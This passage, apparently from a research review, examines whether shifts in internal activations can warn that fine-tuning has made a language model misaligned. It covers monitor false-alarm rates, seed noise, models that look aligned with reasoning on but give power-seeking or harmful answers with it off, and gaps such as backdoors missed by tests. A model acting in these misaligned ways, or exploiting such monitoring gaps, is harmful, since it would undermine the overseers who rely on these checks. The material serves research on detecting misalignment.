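| Monitor | True alarms if 0.1% are dangerous | If 1% are dangerous | If 10% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 5% | 33% | 85% |
| Length of the raw shift | 4% | 28% | 81% |
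| Distance along the main axis | 2% | 15% | 65% |
| One persona vector | 0.4% | 4% | 30% |

An alarm based on the length of the raw shift is almost as likely to be true as one based on the seven traits, but this method misses 24 of every 100 dangerous models instead of two. The estimate that one-third of alarms are true is also uncertain. The share would be 71% if the false-alarm rate were 0.4% and 18% if it were 4.4%, the two ends of the interval for that rate.

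Applying checkpoint rates to whole runs assumes they are the same, but the rates for runs could be higher or lower. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so the monitor flagged none of the 12 runs that stayed safe. With so few safe runs, that result is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 22% per run.

If an auditor acts on the first alarm in a run, each safe run has 13 chances to trigger a false alarm, one at each checkpoint. If false alarms occurred independently at 2% of checkpoints, 23% of safe runs would have at least one, and only about 4% of the flagged runs would be dangerous. Errors within a run are probably correlated, so the real share of safe runs with a false alarm should be lower than 23%. The auditor needs to measure that share on complete safe runs.

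A monitor can be useful even if two thirds of its alarms are false. In the example, developers would run the full behavioural test on the 296 flagged models instead of all 10,000. If that test caught 90% of the dangerous models among them and wrongly failed 5% of the safe ones, it would leave 88 true alarms and 10 false ones. This works only if the behavioural test can detect the problem that caused the alarm.

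### When a model's answers barely change

A model can pass a behavioural test in its normal configuration and fail the same test in another. Kaplan found this in the medical-advice fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers. To test behaviour, Kaplan asked the models 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether they would take resources, access or autonomy they didn't need. Kaplan took the internal readings with the prompts and code of Nghiem and colleagues.

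The internal column below gives the power-seeking reading as a percentage of the difference between the fully harmless and fully harmful fine-tunes. The next two columns give the change from the harmless fine-tune in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points. The last two give the share of answers to new medical questions that were harmful.

| Harmful share of data | Internal reading | Aligned answers, reasoning off | Aligned answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, off | Harmful medical answers, on |
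|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 20% | −4.7 | 0.0 | 8% | 0% |
| 50% | 49% | −15.0 | −0.9 | 25% | 0% |
| 75% | 71% | −30.4 | −1.2 | 42% | 2% |
| 90% | 94% | −36.1 | −8.7 | 51% | 4% |
| 100% | 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 | 54% | 7% |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers showed no clear change until 90% of the training data were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the share of harmful data grew, and the internal reading rose too. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, behaved like Qwen with reasoning off. At 75% harmful data, its aligned answers had fallen by 19 points and its power-seeking reading had reached 94% of the full shift.

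A small amount of reasoning removed most of the effect. In a separate experiment with the 75% model, aligned answers fell by 21 points with no reasoning and by 5 points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots also seemed to remove part of the effect, though that result is less certain.

The model doesn't seem to have been hiding bad intentions, since under 2% of its replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. This may be because the training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning mainly changed how the model answers directly. Kaplan suggests testing this by adding reasoning to the training data.

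The internal readings may closely match the answers given with reasoning off partly because Kaplan also took the readings with reasoning off, on the prompt itself. The study has no readings from after the model had reasoned, which might have looked more like its reasoned answers. The readings therefore reflect how the model learned to answer directly, and don't predict what it will say after thinking.

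### Seed noise in the internal readings

The steady rise in the readings is less certain at low doses. The next table compares the readings with the difference between two fully harmful runs that used different seeds, again as percentages of the full shift.

| Trait | 25% harmful | 50% harmful | 75% harmful | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 20% | 49% | 71% | 16% |
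| Honesty | 19% | 42% | 66% | 12% |
| Harmlessness | 54% | 81% | 101% | 2% |
| Corrigibility | 18% | 37% | 56% | 21% |
| Confidence | 13% | 35% | 58% | 22% |

At 25% harmful data, the corrigibility and confidence readings are smaller than the difference between seeds, and the power-seeking reading is only slightly larger. Error bars based only on the choice of prompts would have made all five shifts look clear. By 75%, every reading is well above the seed difference. The noise estimates are rough because they come from only three pairs of runs across the two models.

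A shift far larger than seed noise can still come mostly from harmless training. Fine-tuning Qwen on correct medical advice shifted its power-seeking reading about twice as much as the further shift from harmful content. So roughly two thirds of the fully harmful model's shift from the unmodified model would have appeared with correct advice. An auditor who set a threshold using only the unmodified model and seed noise would flag the correct-advice model for power-seeking, even though its answers hadn't become more self-interested.

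### Behaviour as ground truth

A monitor trained on behavioural labels learns to overlook the misalignment that those labels miss. If developers had labelled the 75% model by its answers with reasoning on, they would have called it safe. They would have counted an alarm as false, and a predictor trained on that label would have learned to treat the shift as harmless. If they had used its answers with reasoning off, they would have counted the same alarm as correct.

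Whether a fine-tune appears harmful depends as much on the behaviour tested as on the configuration. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice didn't make either model more self-interested, but it lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points in Llama and 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons and treats them as exploratory.

Nghiem and colleagues checked their labels with a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with GPT-4o on which of the 36 final checkpoints were dangerous. They also ran a separate test with 140 prompts and different grading rules, and its results matched the monitor's decisions on 96.4% of all checkpoints. These checks make it unlikely that the results depend on one judge or one set of questions, but they don't cover misalignment that appears only in special contexts, or a backdoor whose trigger is missing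 from every test.

One remedy is to test each calibration model in several configurations and label it by the worst result:

$$y = \max_c\, y_c,$$

where $y_c$ is the share of misaligned answers in configuration $c$. The configurations could include reasoning on and off, different system prompts, and prompts that resemble the training data.

Labeling a model by the worst of several results also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a model's true misalignment rate is 3% in every configuration. Its measured rate would exceed the 6% threshold in about 6.5% of 72-question tests, but the highest rate from five independent tests would exceed it 29% of the time. To offset this, developers would need more questions per configuration or a higher threshold for the worst result.

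Even with this remedy, when an alarm conflicts with the behavioural label, the monitor may be wrong, or it may have detected something that the questions didn't reveal. An auditor should therefore test the model in other configurations before counting the alarm as false.

### A clear shift without a changed mechanism

A link with behaviour can make a shift a useful warning sign without explaining what fine-tuning changed inside the model. Chen and colleagues ran a causal test of the shift from their function-calling fine-tune. Using the co-activation graphs of the base and fine-tuned models, they proceeded as follows:

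1. Find the features that send connections only in the fine-tuned model's graph, $D_{\text{ft}}$, and those that do so only in the base model's graph, $D_{\text{base}}$.
2. In each model, replace each set's contribution to the activations with its contribution on a different prompt.
3. Measure the effect $\Delta$ on the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities don't change.
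4. Check that each set has a larger effect in its own model than random features that are active about as often.
5. Test whether the features specific to the fine-tuned graph matter more after fine-tuning.

The last step uses the interaction

$$J = \big[\Delta(\text{ft}, D_{\text{ft}}) - \Delta(\text{ft}, D_{\text{base}})\big] - \big[\Delta(\text{base}, D_{\text{ft}}) - \Delta(\text{base}, D_{\text{base}})\big].$$

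A positive $J$ would mean that the features specific to the fine-tuned graph had gained importance in the fine-tuned model relative to those specific to the base graph. The researchers repeated the test with three graph sizes on 4,816 prompts, and decided beforehand to call the result mixed unless all three sizes led to the same conclusion.

| Connections in each graph | Effect of $D_{\text{ft}}$ in fine-tuned model, relative to random features | Effect of $D_{\text{base}}$ in base model, relative to random features | $J$ (95% interval) |
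|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 times | 0.3 times | Not interpreted, because the check failed |
| 5,000 | 22 times | 2.0 times | −0.027 (−0.033 to −0.022) |
| 10,000 | 12 times | 7.9 times | −0.016 (−0.022 to −0.011) |

The features affected the output, but fine-tuning hadn't made them more important. With 5,000 connections, disrupting $D_{\text{ft}}$ changed the fine-tuned model's predictions by 0.55 and the base model's by 0.58. The base model already relied on these features, even though their connections weren't among the strongest in its graph. The overall results were mixed, so Chen and colleagues claim that the structure shifted reproducibly, but not that the mechanism changed.

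A second experiment helps explain how the graph can change without a matching change in computation. Fine-tuning had weakened many connections into one very general feature for numbers and formatting. Removing the features that fed into it raised its activity by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in the fine-tuned one. If the connections carried a causal influence, the effect should have been smaller after fine-tuning. Two features can become less active together while the influence of one on the other stays about the same.

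Auditors can also test a trait direction by subtracting the shift along it, $(\Delta \cdot d)\,d$, from the fine-tuned model's activations and repeating the behavioural questions. If this reduces misaligned answers more than subtracting an equally long vector in a random direction does, movement along the trait direction probably contributes to them. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor doesn't include this test, so it can detect the onset of misalignment but can't identify its cause.

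## What published studies report about their own variance

An error bar covers only the variation that the researchers sampled. Studies of misalignment often give one for how frequently a model misbehaves, but fewer repeat the fine-tune to learn how much the activation shift itself varies. To see what a study's error bars support, a reader can ask five questions:

1. How many times did the researchers repeat each fine-tune with a new seed?
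2. How many layers, token positions, extraction methods or dictionaries did they try?
3. On how many sets of reading prompts did they measure the shift?
4. What did they compare the shift with?
5. Does the shift have an error bar, or only the behaviour?

### Error bars on behaviour

Wang and colleagues found the toxic-persona feature in GPT-4o using one dictionary, trained on the model's middle layer, and 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They ranked the dictionary's features by how much their activation rose on average across nine misaligned models, each fine-tuned on a different kind of bad data. Adding the toxic-persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour.

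Wang and colleagues plotted misalignment scores for three seeds of each fine-tune, which shows how much the behaviour varies between runs. Their evidence for the feature itself comes mostly from the variety of datasets. They found that any one misaligned model was enough to bring the most relevant features to the top of the ranking, and that the rise in activation on a single prompt could separate the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is good evidence that the feature accompanies misalignment in GPT-4o, but it can't show whether another dictionary would contain the same feature.

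Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned each model on harmful answers and on matched harmless answers in three domains, and ranked features by the difference between the two. They then searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the features that could cause misalignment. Many of these documents were about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from them did.

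Every fine-tune in the study used seed 0, so its confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs. This matters most for claims that compare two fine-tunes. Gemma 3 gave 10.4% misaligned answers after training on pairs written from the selected documents, and 4.0% after training on pairs from random ones. A test that pooled such comparisons across models and learning rates gave p < 0.001, but it also left out variation between training runs. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found rates from 0.1% to 5.5% across five seeds of one recipe in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. That 5.4-point range is almost as wide as the 6.4-point gap in Gemma 3, so the effect of the selected documents is less certain than the p-value suggests.

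Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted a small set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful, and derived the directions from the differences between the two runs. Removing these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.

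The main result used three seeds, and the interval around the 27.7% (21.3% to 34.6%) comes from resampling groups of prompts. The random control was a single draw, so its interval doesn't show how much the result would change with another random set. Random directions also account for less of the activation than directions taken from real text, and Nadaf didn't run a control matched for this difference. The drop is far too large to be seed noise, but part of it could come from removing more information than the random control did. The fine-tuned model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, so the directions evidently carried more than broad misalignment.

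### Error bars on an agent's grades

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports intervals for the variation between runs of the AI agent that interpreted the shifts. Minder and colleagues averaged activation differences over 10,000 samples of web text and ran the agent five times on each fine-tuned model. All five runs on a model used the same differences, so the intervals measure how consistently the agent interprets a given shift.

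The 33 models are still a form of replication, because each came from a separate fine-tune. The agent identified the broad aim of training in 30 of them. If the models were independent, the 95% interval for its success rate would be 76% to 98%. The real uncertainty is larger, because 20 of the models each learned one of only five sets of false facts. The study supports a general claim about narrow fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how much any one model's shift would change if the fine-tune were rerun.

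Minder and colleagues also compared the measured shift with 64 differences between the model's own activations at random tokens. This is a stricter baseline than random vectors, which may point in directions that later layers ignore. For each direction, they replaced the fine-tuned activation along it with the base model's and measured how much this worsened the fine-tuned model's predictions on the fine-tuning data. The measured shift had a much larger effect than the differences between tokens.

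### A seed check after a reader's question

In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) repeated the search for persona features in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and measured the shift at the last token before the answer, using the medical questions from the training data. They listed the 200 features most similar in direction to the shift, from a dictionary of 131,072, and picked ten that seemed related to misalignment. Removing those ten from the fine-tuned model significantly reduced its misaligned answers.

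The study first reported results from one fine-tune of each model. After a reader asked whether different LoRA starting values would give a different top 200, the researchers ran each fine-tune with three seeds and compared the lists.

| Features | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Top 200, shared by all three seeds | 145 | 158 |
| The ten highlighted features, in all three lists | 10 | 5 |
| The ten highlighted features, in at least two lists | 10 | 9 |

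Three random lists of 200 would almost never share even one feature, so the lists are clearly stable. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the cutoff at 200, since 93–100% of one seed's top 100 features were in another seed's top 200. Individual features are less stable, since half of the ten highlighted Qwen features were missing from at least one seed's list. A reader can't identify those features from a single run.

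The check also doesn't show why the features rose. Arditi and Chen were surprised to find that, in Llama, many of the highlighted features also became stronger after training on good medical advice, though usually by less. A feature could therefore recur in every seed because any medical fine-tune strengthens it. Running three seeds on the good advice as well would show whether the difference between good and bad advice is larger than the variation between runs.

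All three seeds shared one dictionary. In a separate comparison of four Llama dictionaries trained on different mixes of text, the one trained without chat data yielded substantially fewer features related to misalignment. Vetter and colleagues later found that three of their four misalignment-inducing Llama features, and one of their Qwen features, matched features from this study. That supports the choice of features, but both studies used the same dictionaries, so it isn't independent evidence that the features would appear in others.

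### Error bars on the shift itself

Drake and Eberstadt repeated their fine-tunes and reported how much the shift varied. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and, as a control, on secure answers to the same coding requests. They projected each shift onto a misalignment direction, which is the mean activation for misaligned answers minus the mean for aligned answers. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the LoRA results over five seeds, in the units of the activations.

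| Model before fine-tuning | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.6 ± 1.4 | 0.2 ± 0.8 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 7.9 ± 1.2 | 0.4 ± 1.2 |

In the instruction-tuned model, the averages for insecure and secure code differ by 7.5, about six times the standard deviation between seeds. This supports the claim that insecure code reliably moves this model further along this direction than secure code does. Few single-run studies can support such a claim.

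One of the five runs shifted by 6.6 along the direction, close to the average, but only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, the same as for its control. In the other four runs, 2.9% to 5.5% of answers were misaligned. If one run in five behaves this way, there is a 51% chance that none of a study's three seeds will show it.

Drake and Eberstadt also repeated the fine-tunes in which they updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. With the first seed, insecure code appeared to push the model further away from the misalignment direction than secure code did. The cosines between the shift and that direction differed by −0.05 (insecure minus secure). Over four seeds, the average difference was −0.008, with a standard deviation of 0.032, so the apparent effect of insecure code was probably noise.

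The insecure and secure runs in each pair shared a seed, but this doesn't seem to have reduced the noise in their difference. The standard deviations were 0.022 for the insecure runs and 0.011 for the secure ones. If the runs in a pair varied independently, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.025, which is less than the observed 0.032. Four pairs are too few to establish whether a shared seed cancels training noise.

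### How similar two directions have to be

A claim that two fine-tunes move a model in the same direction also needs a comparison with reruns, because even two runs on the same data don't give identical directions. Soligo and colleagues (2025) argue for a common direction in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Soligo and colleagues extracted a direction from one misaligned fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, used it to steer the original model, and removed it from that fine-tune and two others of the same model.

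Nadaf's measurement on the same model supports the idea. The shifts from fine-tunes on medical, financial and sports advice had an average similarity of 0.90, with values between 0.84 and 0.94 at each of 24 layers. Random adapters of matching size had a similarity of 0.11. Because the similarity was high at each layer, the result probably does not depend on a lucky choice of layer.

Drake and Eberstadt found much less agreement in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They compared misalignment directions from four kinds of harmful data after whitening the activations, which stops the most variable coordinates from dominating. The code and medical directions had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs had cosines of 0.03 to 0.12. The financial and sports directions had a cosine of 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after it, so whether two directions count as the same depends on the measure.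 The two studies measured different things in models of different sizes, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

To judge these values, Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from different seeds of the insecure-code fine-tune, which had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. The code and medical directions are therefore much less alike than two reruns on the same data. When they recomputed the code direction from each of four seeds, its cosine with the medical direction ranged from 0.18 to 0.30. Resampling the answers would have given a misleadingly narrow error bar of only a few thousandths.

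In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025; not the Chen group that built the rerun bands) introduced a way to build such directions without a misaligned fine-tune. They prompt a model to show a trait and its opposite, then subtract its average activations over the second set of answers from those over the first. According to Drake and Eberstadt, adding such a vector during fine-tuning can stop a model from acquiring the trait, and projecting activations onto it can help screen training data.

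Drake and Eberstadt rebuilt the "evil" vector from the released prompts and tested it in three versions of Qwen2.5-32B. It raised misaligned answers above a random-direction control in all three, most in the instruction-tuned model, where they rose from 0% to 11.5%. This independently supports the vector's effect on behaviour. But its cosine with their own misalignment direction was only 0.35 to 0.55, so measuring the same shift along each could give quite different results. Removing the vector from a misaligned model also did not reduce its misalignment, while removing the model's own direction roughly halved it.

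### The studies side by side

The table also includes four studies from earlier sections. "Not checked" leaves open whether a study reports the information.

| Study | Seeds per fine-tune | Extraction choices | Sets of reading prompts | Baseline | What has an error bar or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runjin Chen and colleagues | Not checked | Average over answer tokens; others not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
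| Soligo and colleagues | Not checked | Difference of means; others not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Wang and colleagues | 3, shown for behaviour | One layer, one dictionary | One, of 44 prompts | Original model; fine-tunes on correct data | Behaviour; shift not checked |
| Minder and colleagues | No repeats in the main text | One layer, up to 128 token positions | One, of 10,000 web texts | Original model; random activation differences | The agent's grades |
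| Arditi and Chen | 1, then 3 | One layer per model after a search; four dictionaries in Llama | One, of medical questions | Original model; fine-tune on good advice | Overlap of feature lists |
| Drake and Eberstadt | 5 for the main comparison, but 4 for the shift with all weights; 1 for several other results | One group of layers, two directions | Two | Original model; secure-code fine-tune | Shift and behaviour |
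| Nadaf | 3 for the main result | 24 layers for shared shifts | Not checked for the shift | Random directions and adapters | Behaviour, over prompts; range of shift similarity over layers |
| Vetter and colleagues | 1 | Two or three layers per model | One, of 44 prompts | Matched harmless fine-tune | Behaviour and steering |
| Chen and colleagues | 4 to 20 | Five measures | Two | Original model; reruns | Shift |
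| Nghiem and colleagues | 3 | Four layers per model; prompt subsets and paraphrases | One, of 115 prompts | Original model; benign control; random drift | Shift and behaviour |
| Kaplan | 2 for some harmful fine-tunes | One, following Nghiem and colleagues | One, of 115 prompts | Fine-tune on correct advice | Shift and behaviour |
| Kassem and colleagues | Not checked | One crosscoder design | Not checked | One pair of identical models | Not checked |

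Variation from the choice of reading prompts is easy to overlook. The table lists two sets of reading prompts for only two studies, Chen and colleagues and Drake and Eberstadt, and in both the second set changed a result. On function-calling prompts, Chen and colleagues could no longer detect their supervised fine-tune. In Drake and Eberstadt's study, the second set changed the sign of a shift.

### When the training method changes the sign

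Results can be consistent across seeds for one fine-tuning recipe and still be wrong for another. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the same models on the same insecure code for the same number of steps, once with LoRA and once by updating all the weights. They ran LoRA at several ranks, since a higher rank lets the added weights make more complex changes.

The next table shows the cosine between the shift and the misalignment direction for one seed. Drake and Eberstadt measured the shift on the answers they had used to compute the direction, and again on an independent set of 200 answers that the original instruction-tuned model wrote to other questions.

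| Starting model and method | Cosine, original answers | Cosine, independent answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, LoRA rank 1 | +0.17 | −0.03 | 10.4% |
| Instruction-tuned, LoRA rank 32 | +0.11 | −0.04 | 5.1% |
| Instruction-tuned, LoRA rank 64 | +0.05 | −0.08 | 1.3% |
| Instruction-tuned, all weights | −0.10 | −0.21 | 0.1% |
| Base, LoRA rank 32 | +0.15 | +0.12 | 4.0% |
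| Base, all weights | −0.07 | −0.18 | 0.0% |

On the original answers, LoRA moved the instruction-tuned model towards the misalignment direction and full fine-tuning moved it away. The average shift across five LoRA seeds was more than six standard deviations above zero, while all four seeds of full fine-tuning gave a negative cosine. Each set of seeds supports a confident conclusion about the sign, so a researcher who used only one method would not have discovered the disagreement by running more seeds.

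Whether a shift was positive or negative also depended on the starting model and the reading prompts. On the independent answers, every shift in the instruction-tuned model was negative, including those from LoRA, and full fine-tuning still moved it furthest from the misalignment direction. In the base model, the two methods produced shifts of opposite sign on both sets of answers. The safest conclusion is therefore that LoRA produced a more positive shift along that direction than full fine-tuning did. The measurements on the independent answers used only one seed.

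The length of the shift would have been a poor warning sign of misalignment here. Full fine-tuning moved the instruction-tuned model about 1.75 times as far as rank-1 LoRA did, but it produced almost no misaligned answers, whereas 10.4% of the LoRA model's answers were misaligned.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small LoRA update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens an existing misaligned persona that makes such code more likely. Full fine-tuning, they suggest, can learn the narrow skill directly. As evidence, they found that pushing the original model away from the persona made it worse at predicting insecure code, while doing the same to the fully fine-tuned model made almost no difference. The explanation is plausible, but the test used one seed.

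The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning also depends on the training data. When trained on bad medical advice, the 32-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 25–29% of the time with LoRA and 21–22% with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning is therefore not necessarily safer in general, and a negative shift in one training recipe is not evidence that another is safe.

### Large effects without reruns

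Researchers have a reasonable defence for leaving out a rerun band: some effects are too large for seed noise to explain. Suppose a study has one run of each of two recipes, and their results differ by $\delta$. For seed noise to explain that difference at the usual 5% level, the standard deviation between seeds would have to be at least

$$\sigma_{\text{needed}} = \frac{\delta}{1.96\sqrt{2}} \approx \frac{\delta}{2.8}.$$

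Vetter and colleagues' basic result passes this test easily, so more seeds aren't needed to show that the harmful data made their models misaligned. After harmful training, the models gave 16.7% to 35.0% misaligned answers, while the matched harmless fine-tunes never exceeded 0.4%. The smallest gap was 16.3 points, so the standard deviation between seeds would have to be about 6 points for the result to fail. Drake and Eberstadt measured standard deviations of about 2.5 points for models with similar rates of misalignment. The harmful fine-tune also gave more misaligned answers in all twelve pairs.

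The same argument can work for an activation shift if researchers have measured seed noise in a similar training recipe. The shift must exceed that noise by a wide margin, because the spread between reruns can differ severalfold between training methods. The argument can't support a small effect, such as the −0.05 difference in cosine that disappeared with more seeds.

### What steering can establish

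Steering changes the activations of a fixed model, so testing its effect on that model doesn't require repeating the fine-tuning. The relevant noise comes from the sampled answers, the questions and the choice of control directions. In Vetter and colleagues' study, steering with one feature raised the rate of misaligned answers in Gemma 3 to 62%. They also tested 50 random features per model, and in the other three models those features gave an average best rate of at most 0.2%. This is strong evidence that the chosen feature can cause misaligned answers.

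Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature's activation rose during fine-tuning and how strongly the feature caused misalignment when they steered with it. A rise in a feature therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning caused misalignment by strengthening that feature. Ranking features by their shift and then steering with the top ones can find features that matter, but the size of the shift doesn't predict which matter most.

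Removing a direction from a fine-tuned model tests the direction's role more directly. Nadaf removed the persona directions from an already misaligned model as it answered, and misalignment fell by 36%, with an interval of 17% to 52%. The directions contributed to that model's behaviour, but most of the misalignment remained. Nadaf would need to repeat the test on other runs of the recipe to claim that the directions contribute equally in those runs.

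A direction's causal role can also change with the training setup. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the misalignment direction from the activations during LoRA training on insecure code, misaligned answers fell from about 5% to about 1% in three seeds. When they subtracted a fixed multiple of a similar direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers in a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 24% to 50%, also over three seeds. The interventions differed too, since removing the component sets it to zero, while subtracting a vector can push it past zero. Even so, a successful intervention on one kind of data doesn't guarantee the same result on another.

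### What replication across models can establish

Fine-tuning several models can also replace reruns for some claims, because each fine-tune includes its own training noise. This is true even if every run uses seed 0, since the models and datasets differ. If a study fine-tunes $M$ independently chosen models once each, the standard error of the average shift is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{M}}.$$

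The observed spread between models already includes both differences between the models and variation between seeds. Suppose four models have shifts of 4, 5, 6 and 9 on a common scale. The average is 6 and the standard error is 1.1, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.6 to 9.4. A researcher can conclude that this kind of fine-tuning shifts such models on average, but not that the fourth model is especially sensitive, because its shift of 9 could come from an unusual seed.

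Replication doesn't average out anything the models share. If every shift comes from the same prompts and extraction method, an unsuitable choice of either can affect all four results in the same way. The table lists which claims need reruns.

| Claim | Can it stand without a rerun band? | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This direction can make this model misaligned | Yes | Steering, with many random directions for comparison |
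| Narrow fine-tuning usually leaves readable traces | Yes | Many different fine-tunes, and models without such training to measure false alarms |
| Harmful data made these models misaligned | Yes, if the effect is large | Matched harmless fine-tunes |
| Harmful data strengthened this particular feature | Usually not | Reruns with harmful and harmless data, and more dictionaries |
| One dataset shifts a model further than another | Not if the difference is small | Reruns with both datasets |
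| Two datasets shift a model in the same direction | No | Reruns with one dataset, to show how similar two directions can be |
| One model's shift is unusually large | No | Reruns of a harmless recipe |
| Training on this data always shifts models towards misalignment | No, and reruns alone are not enough | Other training methods, models and reading prompts |

For the claims that do need reruns, even a few can expose a serious mistake. Three extra seeds overturned Drake and Eberstadt's apparent effect of insecure code under full fine-tuning, and Arditi and Chen used three seeds per model to find which highlighted Qwen features were unstable. Neither check reaches the 19 reruns that a rank test needs for p ≤ 0.05, but readers can still learn far more from a study that reports three seeds than from a study with one.
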